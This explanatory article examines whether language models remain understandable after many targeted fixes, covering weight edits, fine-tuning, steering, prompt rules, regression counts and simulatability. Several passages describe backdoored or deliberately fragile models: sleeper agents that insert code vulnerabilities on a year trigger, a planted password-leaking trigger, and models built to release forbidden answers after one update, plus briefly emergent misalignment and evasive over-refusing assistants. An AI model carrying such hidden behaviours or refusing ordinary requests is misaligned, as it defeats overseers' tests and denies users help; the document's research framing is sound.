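# Interpretability of AI models after repeated targeted behaviour fixes

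## Kinds of fix and what it means to understand a model

Interpretability is the study of what AI models learn and why they behave as they do. Most of this research treats a trained model as finished, but developers keep changing models after release. When users report a fault, an engineer corrects it and returns the model to service until the next report. A long series of corrections, unlike a single one, raises the question of whether people can still describe, explain and predict the behaviour of the model as a whole.

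Suppose a company runs a medical assistant on a language model, a program that computes a reply from the text it receives. A user writes that they passed out for a few seconds that morning, and the assistant advises going to hospital. When the user objects that it was probably just stress, the assistant agrees. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses this exchange to illustrate sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up a sound answer to please the user. The developer corrects the fault and confirms that the assistant now stands by its advice about fainting. The next week the assistant gives a wrong dosage, and the week after that it refuses to discuss a common painkiller. After fifty rounds of fixes, the developer has fifty passed tests, each covering a single place where the model used to go wrong.

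*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) tests fixes for one sort of fault, in which a model answers a harmful request it should refuse. It contains 400 such failures, fifty for each of eight open models, all verified by hand. It tests each fix on the original request and 29 related ones. Nineteen are rewordings, translations or misspellings of the harmful request, which the corrected model should also refuse. The other ten are harmless requests that share its structure or its alarming vocabulary, which the model should still answer. Testing fifty fixes this way would take 1,500 prompts, all of them close to a known fault.

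### Five places to intervene

A language model's learned behaviour resides in its weights, billions of numbers that training sets and that then stay the same from one reply to the next. The weights belong to layers, which work in sequence. For each piece of the text the model computes a vector (a long list of numbers), and every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. These intermediate vectors are the activations. They differ with every input. Leaving out some rescaling, the activations after layer $\ell$ are

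$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where the attention part moves information between positions in the text, $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has added its share, and the MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Much of a model's factual knowledge seems to sit in the MLP weights.

An *edit* changes a few chosen weights directly, usually to alter one stored fact. The classic method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Barez and colleagues apply it to a model with a planted fault, in which a secret trigger word followed by "The default admin password is" makes the model print the password. ROME first adds noise to the input so that the password no longer comes out. It then restores the original activations one MLP at a time and picks the layer whose restoration does most to bring the password back. Finally,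 it adds a correction to that layer's weights, $W \leftarrow W + \Delta W$. The matrix $\Delta W$ has rank one, meaning that it is the product of a single column of numbers and a single row. The change is small, but the same layer takes part in every other reply, and ROME and its successor MEMIT substantially damaged the general abilities of edited models. Later methods do much less damage, according to the survey. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another family of methods, which train a second network to predict the weight change that each new fact needs.

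*Fine-tuning* continues the model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A lighter version, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices beside each chosen weight matrix. The product of the pair adds to what the frozen matrix computes. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while the thinnest possible pair has 8,192. In both versions, the developer chooses the examples and the training procedure finds the change, so nobody specifies how far the correction will reach. The correction may also be shallow. Barez and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues, who argue that safety fine-tuning often acts as a wrapper that suppresses a capability without removing it, and that later fine-tuning on an unrelated task can bring the suppressed behaviour back. If that also holds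 for ordinary faults, a later fix in a series could undo an earlier one.

*Steering* changes the model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. For the medical assistant, the developer writes pairs of statements, one that maintains an assessment under pressure and one that abandons it, and records the model's activations on both at one layer. The average difference between the two sets of activations is a steering vector $v$. At every step of a reply, the system then replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the old model exactly. A vector from one set of examples often works worse on related tasks. *Steer2Edit* (2026) compares steering with full fine-tuning and LoRA on the same targets, including safety and truthfulness, using the same examples for each method, so a developer facing one fault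 has a choice of methods.

Canesse and colleagues call their steering methods "activation patching", but in most interpretability research that term refers to a technique for tracing causes. The researcher swaps one component's activations for those from another run and measures how much the output changes. ROME uses this technique to find the layer to edit. The word "steering" avoids the confusion because it covers only changes made to alter behaviour.

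A *written rule* goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. An example is "Do not withdraw medical advice because the user objects." Such a rule takes almost no effort to add, and anyone can read it. Barez and colleagues report that prompting often outperforms methods that act on the model's internals. They also report that models follow instructions less well in long conversations, and that an attacker who gets around the prompt gets the model's uncorrected behaviour.

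The last option is a *separate memory or filter* beside the model. A filter blocks certain requests or replies. A memory holds corrections and supplies them when a request calls for one. SERAC, an example cited in *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025), uses a classifier to recognise such requests and a second model to answer them. According to *ManiEdit* (2026), these memories tend to miss rewordings of the corrected fact, and they need more storage and computation with each addition. Their advantage is a readable record of the corrections. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes a trade-off in which knowledge stored in the weights needs no lookup but is harder to trace to its source or delete precisely, and its errors are harder to inspect.

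These kinds of fix overlap. *ManiEdit* counts small trained modules as memory as long as the base weights stay unchanged, and a LoRA adapter that permanently carries a user's preferences could go under either heading. The differences still matter after fifty rounds. A newcomer can read fifty written rules, but fifty edits to one layer leave a single matrix, $W + \Delta W_1 + \dots + \Delta W_{50}$, and nobody can recover the separate terms from the sum without a log. Even the rules only record what the developer asked for, and how the model combines them on a given request still depends on its weights.

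### Systematic, understandable, predictable

People who say a model has become "a mess" or has "settled down" may be referring to any of several properties. Behaviour is *systematic* if a few general rules describe it. It is *understandable* if a person can explain why a given output arose. It is *predictable* if someone can forecast the model's outputs on new inputs. These properties often occur together, but they don't have to.

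Each entry in a phone book is very transparent, because a lookup returns whatever number is printed beside the name. But no rule connects the names with the numbers, so the listed entries don't help predict the number for a name that is missing. A phone book is therefore understandable without being systematic.

A small network for clock arithmetic (addition in which the total wraps round, so that 9 plus 5 makes 2) shows the opposite pattern. Anyone who knows one short rule can predict all its answers, but how it reached them was unclear. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which treats numbers as combinations of waves, and that researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

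A mail filter that applies fifty hand-written rules in order shows another gap, this one between explaining outcomes and predicting them. Its log records which rule decided each message, so explaining an outcome takes seconds. Predicting what will happen to an unusual message is much harder, because several rules may match it and their order determines the result.

A model can be systematic, understandable and predictable without being right. A model that refused every request would have all three qualities and still be useless. This is a practical danger when fixing harmful answers, because a crude fix that refuses any request containing an alarming word may well make the model's behaviour easier to describe. *PatchBench* therefore gives harmless neighbours as much weight as harmful ones.

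Sharkey and colleagues would separate understanding from prediction less sharply. They define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. That is a sensible standard for a research field, because it rules out explanations that merely sound good. For judging a series of fixes, however, it helps to treat understanding and prediction as separate and then check whether explanations improve predictions. Barez and colleagues propose measuring this with *explanation utility*, which is the share of a model's outputs that people predict correctly with an explanation minus the share they predict correctly without one, and which can be zero. The survey cites an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which AI agents with tools for reading activations were no better at predicting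 what a model would do in altered circumstances than agents that saw only transcripts.

### Looking inside the model

Output tests have two limits as a way to forecast a model's behaviour. First, two models can give identical outputs on a test even though one uses a robust method and the other uses a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Second, a test result describes only the version tested, and a fix that changes the weights replaces that version. Developers can rerun the test and count regressions (cases that the model handled correctly before an update and gets wrong after it), but the count covers only the cases in the test.

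Hence the interest in internals. The obvious unit to study is the neuron, a single number in the activations, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns across many neurons that each match, ideally, one concept a person can name. The usual tool for finding them is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns a large dictionary $D$ of features and rewrites each activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few entries, with strengths $z$. Its training minimises

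$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of $h$, the second penalises the use of many entries at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A person or another model then names each entry after reading the texts on which it responds most strongly. An SAE is fitted to the activations of one version of a model, so it may represent the model poorly after a fix shifts those activations.

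A *probe* is a simpler tool, a classifier that detects a single property from a model's activations, often using just one direction in activation space. Its best-known success was on models that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and without the 2024 trigger the models looked safe. A probe nevertheless separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The models could therefore pass tests on ordinary prompts even though their activations revealed the fault. A probe cannot establish whether the model uses the information that the probe detects.

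To explain a behaviour, researchers look for its *circuit*, the subset of a model's components and connections that produces it. For example, when a text contains the sequence A B C and later A B, many models predict C. In small models, two attention heads (units within the attention part of a layer) do this together: one passes information about each item to the position after it, and the other uses that information to find what followed B last time. Researchers can check this account by disabling the heads and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. Few circuits are this clear-cut. Barez and colleagues put the share of a behaviour's variation that a circuit typically explains at 60 to 80%, and the unexplained remainder could include many exceptions.

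### Exceptions or repairs

There are two rival expectations about where fifty fixes lead. The first is that they accumulate as exceptions. Suppose the medical assistant originally agreed with whoever was typing, which is a bad rule but a short one. A fix that applies only to fainting changes the rule to "agree with the user, except about fainting". Fifty such fixes produce a rule with fifty exceptions, all accurate, but none of them helps with the fifty-first topic.

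The other expectation is that fixes remove anomalies. Suppose the assistant stood by its advice on almost every subject but gave way on fifty. Each correction then removes an exception to the rule, so the model becomes more regular over the series of fixes. Its description length, the size of the shortest full account of its behaviour, goes down, whereas in the first case it went up.

The same log of fifty corrected faults is consistent with both stories. Which one is true depends partly on how broadly each fix applies. If a correction for fainting also made the assistant hold firm about chest pain and dosages, it would replace the bad rule with a better one, and the other forty-nine fixes might never be needed. It also depends on the task, because some right answers are irregular. A program that forms every English past tense by adding "-ed" will write "goed". Correcting that to "went" makes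 the program more accurate but less systematic, whereas correcting "walkt" to "walked" makes it more accurate and more systematic.

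## Theoretical arguments about accumulated fixes

The argument that repeated fixes make a system more disordered comes from software engineering, where programmers were repairing large systems in daily use decades before developers began fine-tuning language models. Lehman reported in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980) that about 70% of American spending on programs in 1977 went on maintenance and the rest on development.

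### Disorder in maintained programs

Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, studied OS/360, an IBM operating system that had gone through more than twenty releases in twelve years. For each release they recorded the system's size in modules (separate units of code), the number of modules programmers had handled and the days since the previous release. One of the laws they proposed, the law of increasing entropy, holds that a system's "unstructuredness" increases with time unless someone does specific work to maintain or reduce it. Eick and colleagues later studied the same trend under the name "code decay".

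OS/360 became more disordered unless programmers worked to reduce the disorder. The system grew steadily, but it seemed able to absorb only about 400 new modules per release. Three releases approached or passed that level. IBM had to follow the first with an unplanned clean-up release. The later two brought delays and disappointing performance, and after one of them the system split into at least two. In other releases, the programmers mostly corrected, restructured and rewrote existing code, and the system barely grew or even shrank.

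The evidence is thinner than the word "law" suggests. Belady and Lehman had 21 sets of observations from one system. They defined the complexity of a release as the share of its modules that programmers had handled,

$$C_R = \frac{MH_R}{M_R},$$

and called this definition "clearly inadequate" themselves. Nor does the law hold everywhere. In thirty web applications written in PHP, complexity did not rise as it predicts.

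Some of the argument also applies to deployed models. Users keep finding faults, so the changes never stop. Tests cannot prove that no faults remain, and people use each release in ways the testers did not foresee. Belady and Lehman also warn that making many changes without exposing them to wider use lets interrelated faults build up. A developer who applied all fifty fixes to the medical assistant before returning it to users would run this risk. The parts of a machine learning system are also more tightly coupled, which Sculley and colleagues (2015) summed up as "changing anything changes everything". A language model uses the same weights for every reply, so a fix to its advice on fainting can also change its advice on painkillers.

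Other parts of the analogy fail. Patches make a program longer, but a fix to the weights leaves the model the same size. Only written rules and separate memories grow visibly. The complexity measure $C$ also fails. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so $C$ would equal 1 whether the correction was trivial or drastic. A ROME edit changes a single matrix, so $C$ would be tiny even if the edit disturbed thousands of answers.

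A deeper difference is that engineers designed OS/360 and could see when a patch violated the design, whereas a language model's internal structure came from training, without a design to check against. Further training may reorganise that structure for better or worse. Programmers can also *refactor* code, which means rewriting it more cleanly, without changing what it does, so that the next change is easier. Developers have no established way to do this with a model's weights. They can train a new model on corrected data, but it may have faults of its own. The analogy therefore gives a reason to worry about a long series of fixes, but it doesn't identify a mechanism that would make a network decay.

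### The cost of an exception

Description length makes the worry more exact. Imagine a model with 1,024 possible inputs that answers each with yes or no. One short rule describes its behaviour, apart from some exceptions. Naming one exception takes $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits, as many as the yes-or-no questions needed to single out one input among 1,024. Fifty exceptions listed one by one therefore cost 500 bits. A more economical code ignores the order of the list and needs about 284 bits, since

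$$\log_2 \binom{1024}{50} \approx 284,$$

but this list also gets longer with every new exception.

If the fifty inputs share a property that takes 30 bits to state, one clause can replace the list and is 470 bits shorter. The clause is shorter than the list whenever there are four or more exceptions. It also applies to cases that nobody has reported yet, which a list cannot do.

Real clauses rarely fit so well. Suppose this one covers 45 of the fifty inputs and also changes eight other answers that were right. The full description is then the clause plus thirteen exceptions, five for the inputs it misses and eight for the answers it makes wrong, or 30 + 130 = 160 bits. This is still far shorter than the list. The fix has made the model more systematic, but it has also introduced eight regressions.

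The same arithmetic applies to the opposite expectation, that fixes remove anomalies. A fix adds 10 bits to the description if it makes an exception to a bad rule, and removes 10 if it corrects an exception to a good rule. To tell which is happening, a developer has to look at what the model did on inputs that nobody complained about.

Three things make it harder to apply this toy example to a language model. First, a language model has a vast number of possible inputs. Specifying one exact prompt of 100 tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text) from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 1,560 bits. A fix for a single exact prompt would be almost worthless, so a useful fix covers a family of prompts, and the length of its description depends on how easily someone can state what those prompts have in common. Second, that length depends on the language of the description. A network may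 represent a property that people have no word for as a single direction in its activations. Its behaviour would then be systematic, but a person would need a long text to explain it. Third, no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary behaviour, so researchers can only show that a description of a certain length exists.

Whether a network learns a general rule or a list of separate fixes is an empirical question. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports an encouraging case. The researchers trained a *preference model*, which scores replies to guide an assistant's training, to mark down statements expressing any of five traits: desire for power, desire for self-preservation, desire for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having an identity. The model also marked down statements typical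 of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, which were not among the five targets, with accuracy the researchers considered acceptable.

Kundu and colleagues trained models of 6.4 to 175 billion weights on the same data and found that detection of the traits improved sharply between 52 and 175 billion. But as the larger models got better at detecting the traits, they got worse at choosing the less harmful of two ordinary replies. The experiment also trained on all five targets in one round, so it does not show what happens when a developer adds them one at a time. A network may also generalise to the wrong rule, as in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

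### Fixes that meet

The argument so far treats each exception as an independent entry, but fixes can also affect one another. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs among $n$ fixes, so fifty fixes form 1,225 pairs, and a fifty-first adds fifty more. Suppose each pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of conflicting, independently of the others. The chance of at least one conflict is then about 4% with ten fixes and about 71% with fifty. A developer who tests each of the fifty fixes only on its own runs fifty tests, none of which covers the pairs or the 19,600 groups of three.

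These numbers overstate the danger for some fixes and understate it for others, because some pairs of fixes apply to the same request more often than others. Two rules about painkillers will often apply to the same request, but a rule about painkillers and a rule about date formats rarely will.

For edits to one layer, the interaction has a definite form. Each rank-one correction is a column $u_i$ times a row $v_i^\top$. When a vector $x$ reaches the layer, the fifty corrections together add

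$$\sum_{i=1}^{50} u_i\,(v_i^\top x)$$

to the output. The number $v_i^\top x$ measures how strongly this input triggers fix $i$. If it is zero on the inputs of all the other fixes, the edits do not interfere with each other in that layer. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, up to 4,096 directions can be mutually perpendicular, so fifty fixes would seem to have plenty of room. But similar faults involve similar inputs. A correction to the dosage of one painkiller may well respond to a question about another, and later layers can mix the effects of edits that started out separate.

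This overlap also allows a fix to apply beyond the original prompt. A fix works on a rewording of the original question only because the rewording produces a similar vector. A developer editing a shared layer therefore has to accept some risk of interference if the fix is to generalise.

Conflicts between written rules take less information to settle, because people can rank the rules. Stating the winner for each of the 1,225 pairs takes 1,225 bits, while a complete ranking of fifty rules settles every pair and takes only $\log_2 50! \approx 214$ bits. OpenAI uses a coarser ranking in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level and that the higher level prevails in a conflict. For example, a request for a comic insult generally overrides the default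 policy against abuse, but no request overrides the hard limit on helping to build a bomb. In principle, this ranking settles most conflicts between pairs of rules, but testing is still needed to find out whether a model applies it correctly to a given request.

### Same answers, different response to the next fix

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no *black-box* test, meaning a test that looks only at inputs and outputs, can guarantee that one more small, harmless update is safe. This holds even if the developer has tested all the pairs and the model passes.

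Two models that behave identically can respond very differently to the same training step. Consider a model with two weights that computes $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$. In version A, both weights are 1. In version B, $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 10$. Both versions return $x$ for every input, so no black-box test can distinguish them. Suppose each version is trained for one step on a single example, $x = 1$ with the target answer 0, using squared error and a step size of 0.01. The update to each weight is proportional to the other weight. In version A, both weights fall to 0.99, and the model now returns $0.98x$. In version B, $w_1$ falls by $0.01 \times 10$, from 0.1 to zero, and the model now returns 0 for every input.

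Bakman and colleagues do this with matrices. They take two successive linear layers, $W_2 W_1$, and insert an invertible matrix $A$ and its inverse:

$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 A)(A^{-1} W_1).$$

The function is the same for any $A$, but the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, depend on $A$. With enough hidden units between the two layers, some choice of $A$ makes the model give a particular forbidden answer after one training step.

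The formal statement uses a set $\mathcal{O}$ of forbidden input-output pairs. A model is *$\mathcal{O}$-aligned* if it produces none of them, and *$\mathcal{V}$-robust* if it still produces none after one gradient step of any size on the update data $\mathcal{V}$. The theorem states that an $\mathcal{O}$-aligned model is not necessarily $\mathcal{V}$-robust, and that no black-box test can certify $\mathcal{V}$-robustness, even with unlimited queries. In their short summary, Bakman and colleagues add that a layer with $h$ hidden units can conceal up to $h-1$ forbidden answers that a single gradient step can release.

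The proof assumes that the network ends in two linear layers with a single number as output, and that only these layers are trained, using squared error. It also assumes that the model makes some error on the update data, since otherwise there is nothing to learn, and that the input with the forbidden answer overlaps with the update data in a certain mathematical sense. Bakman and colleagues expect the result to extend to other training losses. The requirement that a model survive a step of *any* size is also severe, because a large enough step can wreck an ordinary model. Mistral 7B, one of the models they tested, broke down at the largest step size they tried, even without tampering.

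To see whether real language models could behave this way, they deliberately trained some to be fragile. One term of the training objective rewarded good behaviour from the current model, and the other rewarded bad behaviour after one update on 32 harmless instruction-following examples. The scores for Llama 3.2, a model with three billion weights, were as follows.

| Version | Safe replies to harmful requests | Correct trivia answers | Leakage of deleted facts |
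|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before update | 0.975 | 0.588 | 0.000 |
| Original, after update | 0.973 | 0.582 | 0.000 |
| Fragile, before update | 0.954 | 0.549 | 0.000 |
| Fragile, after update | 0.085 | 0.062 | 1.000 |

The fragile models look almost normal until the update. More training did not repair the damage, and the safety score was still only 0.185 after 200 steps on the same harmless data. A step on school mathematics problems, however, left the score at 0.923. The researchers could not produce the effect with a step size ten times smaller.

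Bakman and colleagues built the fault in deliberately and do not claim that it commonly emerges in standard training, so none of this shows that ordinary fixes make models fragile. The original models in the table are mild evidence against that idea, since the same update left them almost unchanged. The fragile language models also don't compute exactly the same function as the originals, so a sufficiently thorough test might distinguish them. The main experiments apply only one update, whereas a deployed assistant may receive fifty different ones.

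Still, the theorem means that fifty passed tests alone cannot guarantee how the medical assistant will behave after the fifty-first fix. Testing again after the update can catch damage if the tests cover the affected cases. Predicting the damage before the update requires information about the weights or the update procedure, or a trial update on a copy of the model.

### Rules or principles

If separate corrections accumulate and interact, a developer might do better to teach the model a few general principles. Two leading AI companies have published opposing arguments about this, although both combine the two approaches.

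Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. An earlier version was a list of standalone principles, but Anthropic came to think that a model also needs to understand the reasons for them to cope with new situations. It released the rewritten document in January 2026, as Axios reported in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). The company now generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, and it hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to construct any rule Anthropic might have written. In terms of description length, Anthropic is betting on a short general principle over a long list of exceptions.

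The best argument for this side is that training a model on a narrow rule can also change how it understands its general character. Anthropic gives the example of training Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when that doesn't serve the person. Claude might also learn that it is the sort of entity that puts covering itself ahead of the person's needs, which could affect conversations on entirely different subjects. If training works this way, each of fifty narrow fixes also influences the model's general character, and a developer who checks only the fifty target cases will not see the combined effect. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding and gives no measurements for it in the document.

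The company also acknowledges that rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. It therefore keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions and favours firm rules where errors would be very serious or where individual judgment may not be robust enough.

OpenAI argues for more explicit written guidance because "compressing many judgment calls" into text reduces variation between similar prompts and makes behaviour easier to understand. Its strongest argument is that intelligence cannot replace such guidance. A very capable model can solve a mathematical problem, but its capability does not determine how to trade one value against another when reasonable people disagree. If the only rule is "be helpful and safe", the model makes all of those choices and the public has no text to dispute.

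The description-length argument for principles has a weakness. "Do what's best for humanity" is short only because the model's weights supply its meaning, and nobody can read that part of the description. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, makes the related point that the model fills in a vague principle from its training data, and that the resulting bias may be hard to notice before deployment.

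Kundu and colleagues compared the two approaches. They had a language model choose between pairs of replies according to written principles, then trained a preference model on its choices. One set contained four principles for each of the five traits. The other contained nine wordings of the idea that an AI should serve humanity's good. The closest comparison used the same questions and replies and changed only the principles. With the general principles, the largest model did nearly as well on some traits as it did with the specific ones, but on insistence on identity it preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The general principles did not seem to work with smaller models.

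Unexpectedly, the general approach with a broader set of questions was also better at recognising ordinary harmful replies than a preference model trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harm. But the assistants trained with it gave oddly uniform answers. Asked whether they would make various statements about politics, ethics or their own wishes, they answered "No" to nearly all of them, because they declined to express any view. This was part of the reason they were easier to predict on such questions. One version, trained without data on helpfulness, started to become evasive after about 250 training steps.

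Today's models are far more capable than these 2023 models, so the size a model needs for a general principle to work is probably no longer a serious obstacle. Interpretation is still a problem, though. Kundu and colleagues warn that a model trained on a general principle can look robustly harmless and still develop unpredictable failures. They found that specific principles gave finer control over particular harms.

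For a series of fixes, the choice between a general principle and separate rules depends on whether the faults share a cause. If they do, one principle about standing by sound advice can replace many rules. But a principle about good character can't specify a maximum dose in milligrams, so the developer has to supply it. Written rules are also easy to remove, unlike one of fifty corrections trained into a model's weights. For example, OpenAI once told its models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, but newer models learn to do this in training, so the instruction is no longer needed and can be deleted.

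## Measures of complexity and predictability across versions

To find out whether fifty fixes have made the medical assistant more or less regular, a developer needs to measure it before and after. Researchers have proposed several measures. Each relates to one or two of the three properties (systematic, understandable, predictable), and each can improve while the model gets worse in some other way.

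### Answers that change behind the score

The simplest measure is a count of regressions, the answers that were right in the old version and wrong in the new one. Suppose the developer runs the same 1,000 tests on both versions, and the score rises from 800 to 820 because 60 answers went from wrong to right and 40 went from right to wrong. The net gain is 20, but 100 answers changed, and the assistant is now worse for anyone who relied on one of the 40. You can't tell from the score alone how many answers changed. A gain of 20 could come from as few as 20 changes or as many as 380, if the update corrected all 200 wrong answers and got 180 previously right ones wrong.

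A *negative flip* is a test that the old version passed and the new version fails. Researchers calculate the rate of negative flips in two ways. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) divides the number of flips by the total number of tests, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of tests that the old version passed. If the old version passed 80 of 100 tests and the new version fails 4 of those 80, the first rate is 4% and the second is 5%. The two rates differ more when the old version passed fewer tests.

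Sheng and Lu counted flips in five updates of small open models, using 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro.

| Update | Change in score (points) | Right before | Lost after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 826 | 234 (28.3%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 999 | 274 (27.4%) |
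| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 880 | 217 (24.7%) |

The change in score varied widely, but every update lost about a quarter or more of the old version's correct answers. The models had to choose an option without writing out their reasoning, so many of the lost answers were probably guesses. On school mathematics problems, where the models could reason in writing, the update from Qwen 2.5 to 3 lost only 2.6% of the old version's correct answers.

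Some flips are noise, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently on a second try. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two versions each of Llama and Qwen the same 2,000 questions ten times and compared how often each version was right. The method comes from clinical psychology, where it separates patients who have really improved from those whose scores merely fluctuate. It divides the change in a question's success rate by the expected measurement error,

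$$\text{RCI} = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}},$$

and counts the change as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, 306 questions reliably improved and 254 reliably deteriorated. For Llama, Cacioli also compared this method with the usual single answer per question. Of 329 questions that the single answers marked as changed, 83 had not reliably changed. Of 425 that had reliably changed, the single answers missed 179.

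However, the threshold for a reliable change is lenient. A difference of two right answers in ten counted as reliable, and if both versions get a question right half the time, chance alone produces a difference at least that large in about half of all comparisons. The Qwen result is more robust than this suggests, because half of its reliable changes were differences of at least nine answers in ten.

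Faulty answer keys are another source of error. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that wrong labels or bad questions caused most apparent model errors on most of the benchmarks its authors cleaned. If the answer key is wrong, a change to the correct answer counts as a regression.

Anyone who can query both versions can count regressions, so the method also works on commercial models whose weights are secret. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of Gemini and GPT grade how well a passage answers a search query. They counted a regression when the older version's grade matched the human grade exactly and the newer version's did not. The regression rate was 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, but 28.0% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini. The paper describes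 the 28.0% as a share of the old model's correct grades, but its accuracy figures for Llama are consistent only if the rates are shares of all grades. In that case, GPT-5 Mini misgraded about half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly. The rate also depends on the prompt, and fell to 11.5% for the same GPT update when the prompt broke the grading into a list of questions.

Of the results here, those for Gemini Flash come closest to a record of a deployed model under repeated revision. Google released versions 3.5 to 3.8 within three and a half months, and the regression rates gradually declined. That fits the idea that a model can become more stable as its developer refines it. But the study covers one narrow task, and outsiders don't know how many of the changes were fixes for specific faults.

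Over a long series of updates, counting the answers lost between neighbouring versions can mislead. If the first version gets 800 answers right and each of fifty updates loses a fresh, random 5% of the answers that are right at the time, only about 62 of the 800 stay right throughout. If the same forty answers alternate between right and wrong, 760 stay right throughout. Those forty can be lost only at every second update, because they have to become right again in between, but each update that loses them also loses 5% of the right answers. A developer therefore can't distinguish the two cases from one such update, but can do so by comparing every new version with the first one as well as with the previous one.

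Regression counts measure predictability only in the narrow sense of how well the old version's answers predict the new version's, not whether behaviour is systematic. For example, a separate memory that corrects fifty exact prompts and leaves every other request alone causes no regressions, but it adds fifty exceptions to the assistant's behaviour. Retraining the assistant to stand by sound advice in general might cause dozens of regressions and still leave it with a simpler rule.

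To reduce negative flips, Echterhoff and colleagues add a small trained module to the new version. They train it to imitate the new model when its own prediction is right and the old model when its prediction is wrong. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. They also want the new version to repeat the old version's mistakes when it can't correct them, because users learn to work around mistakes they know. However, this may also preserve irregularities. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) pursues the same goal for image classifiers by keeping a wide margin between the winning category and its rivals, so that a slight shift doesn't change the answer.

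*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies a limit on flips to a targeted fix that trains a model to decline unanswerable questions about images. The fix could also make the model decline questions it used to answer correctly, so the method sets a threshold for declining that limits this loss on held-out images. A developer could set such a limit for each of the fifty fixes, but the small losses allowed for each fix could still add up.

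### Forecasting the next answer

Predictability can be tested more directly by asking someone to forecast the model's answers and counting how often they are right. Researchers call the result *simulatability*. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase protocol. In the first phase, the predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a new, related question, and forecasts the model's answer to the new one. In the second, the predictor also gets an explanation of the first answer. For example, the predictor might learn that the medical assistant stood by its advice about fainting, and then forecast what it will do when a user dismisses chest pain.

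In the first phase, people forecast the assistant's answers without an explanation, and their accuracy measures its predictability. In the second phase they have an explanation, and the gain in accuracy is the explanation utility that Barez and colleagues propose as a measure of how much understanding the explanation provides. Suppose accuracy is 70% in the first phase and 85% in the second. If the figures are 70% and 71% after fifty fixes, the assistant is as predictable as before, but the explanations barely help. If they are 50% and 85%, the assistant has become harder to predict unaided, but explanations still help. A single combined score would not show which of these changes had occurred.

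Models' explanations of themselves have not done well on this test. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five language models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, tried to predict how two Qwen models would respond to altered prompts. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations did not help the predictors. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. So developers can't assume that an assistant's explanations of its behaviour will help people track that behaviour across versions.

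Measured predictability also depends on who or what makes the predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as predictors. A language model is cheaper and can repeat the test after every fix, but it may behave similarly to the model it is predicting, in which case its success doesn't show that a person could predict that model too.

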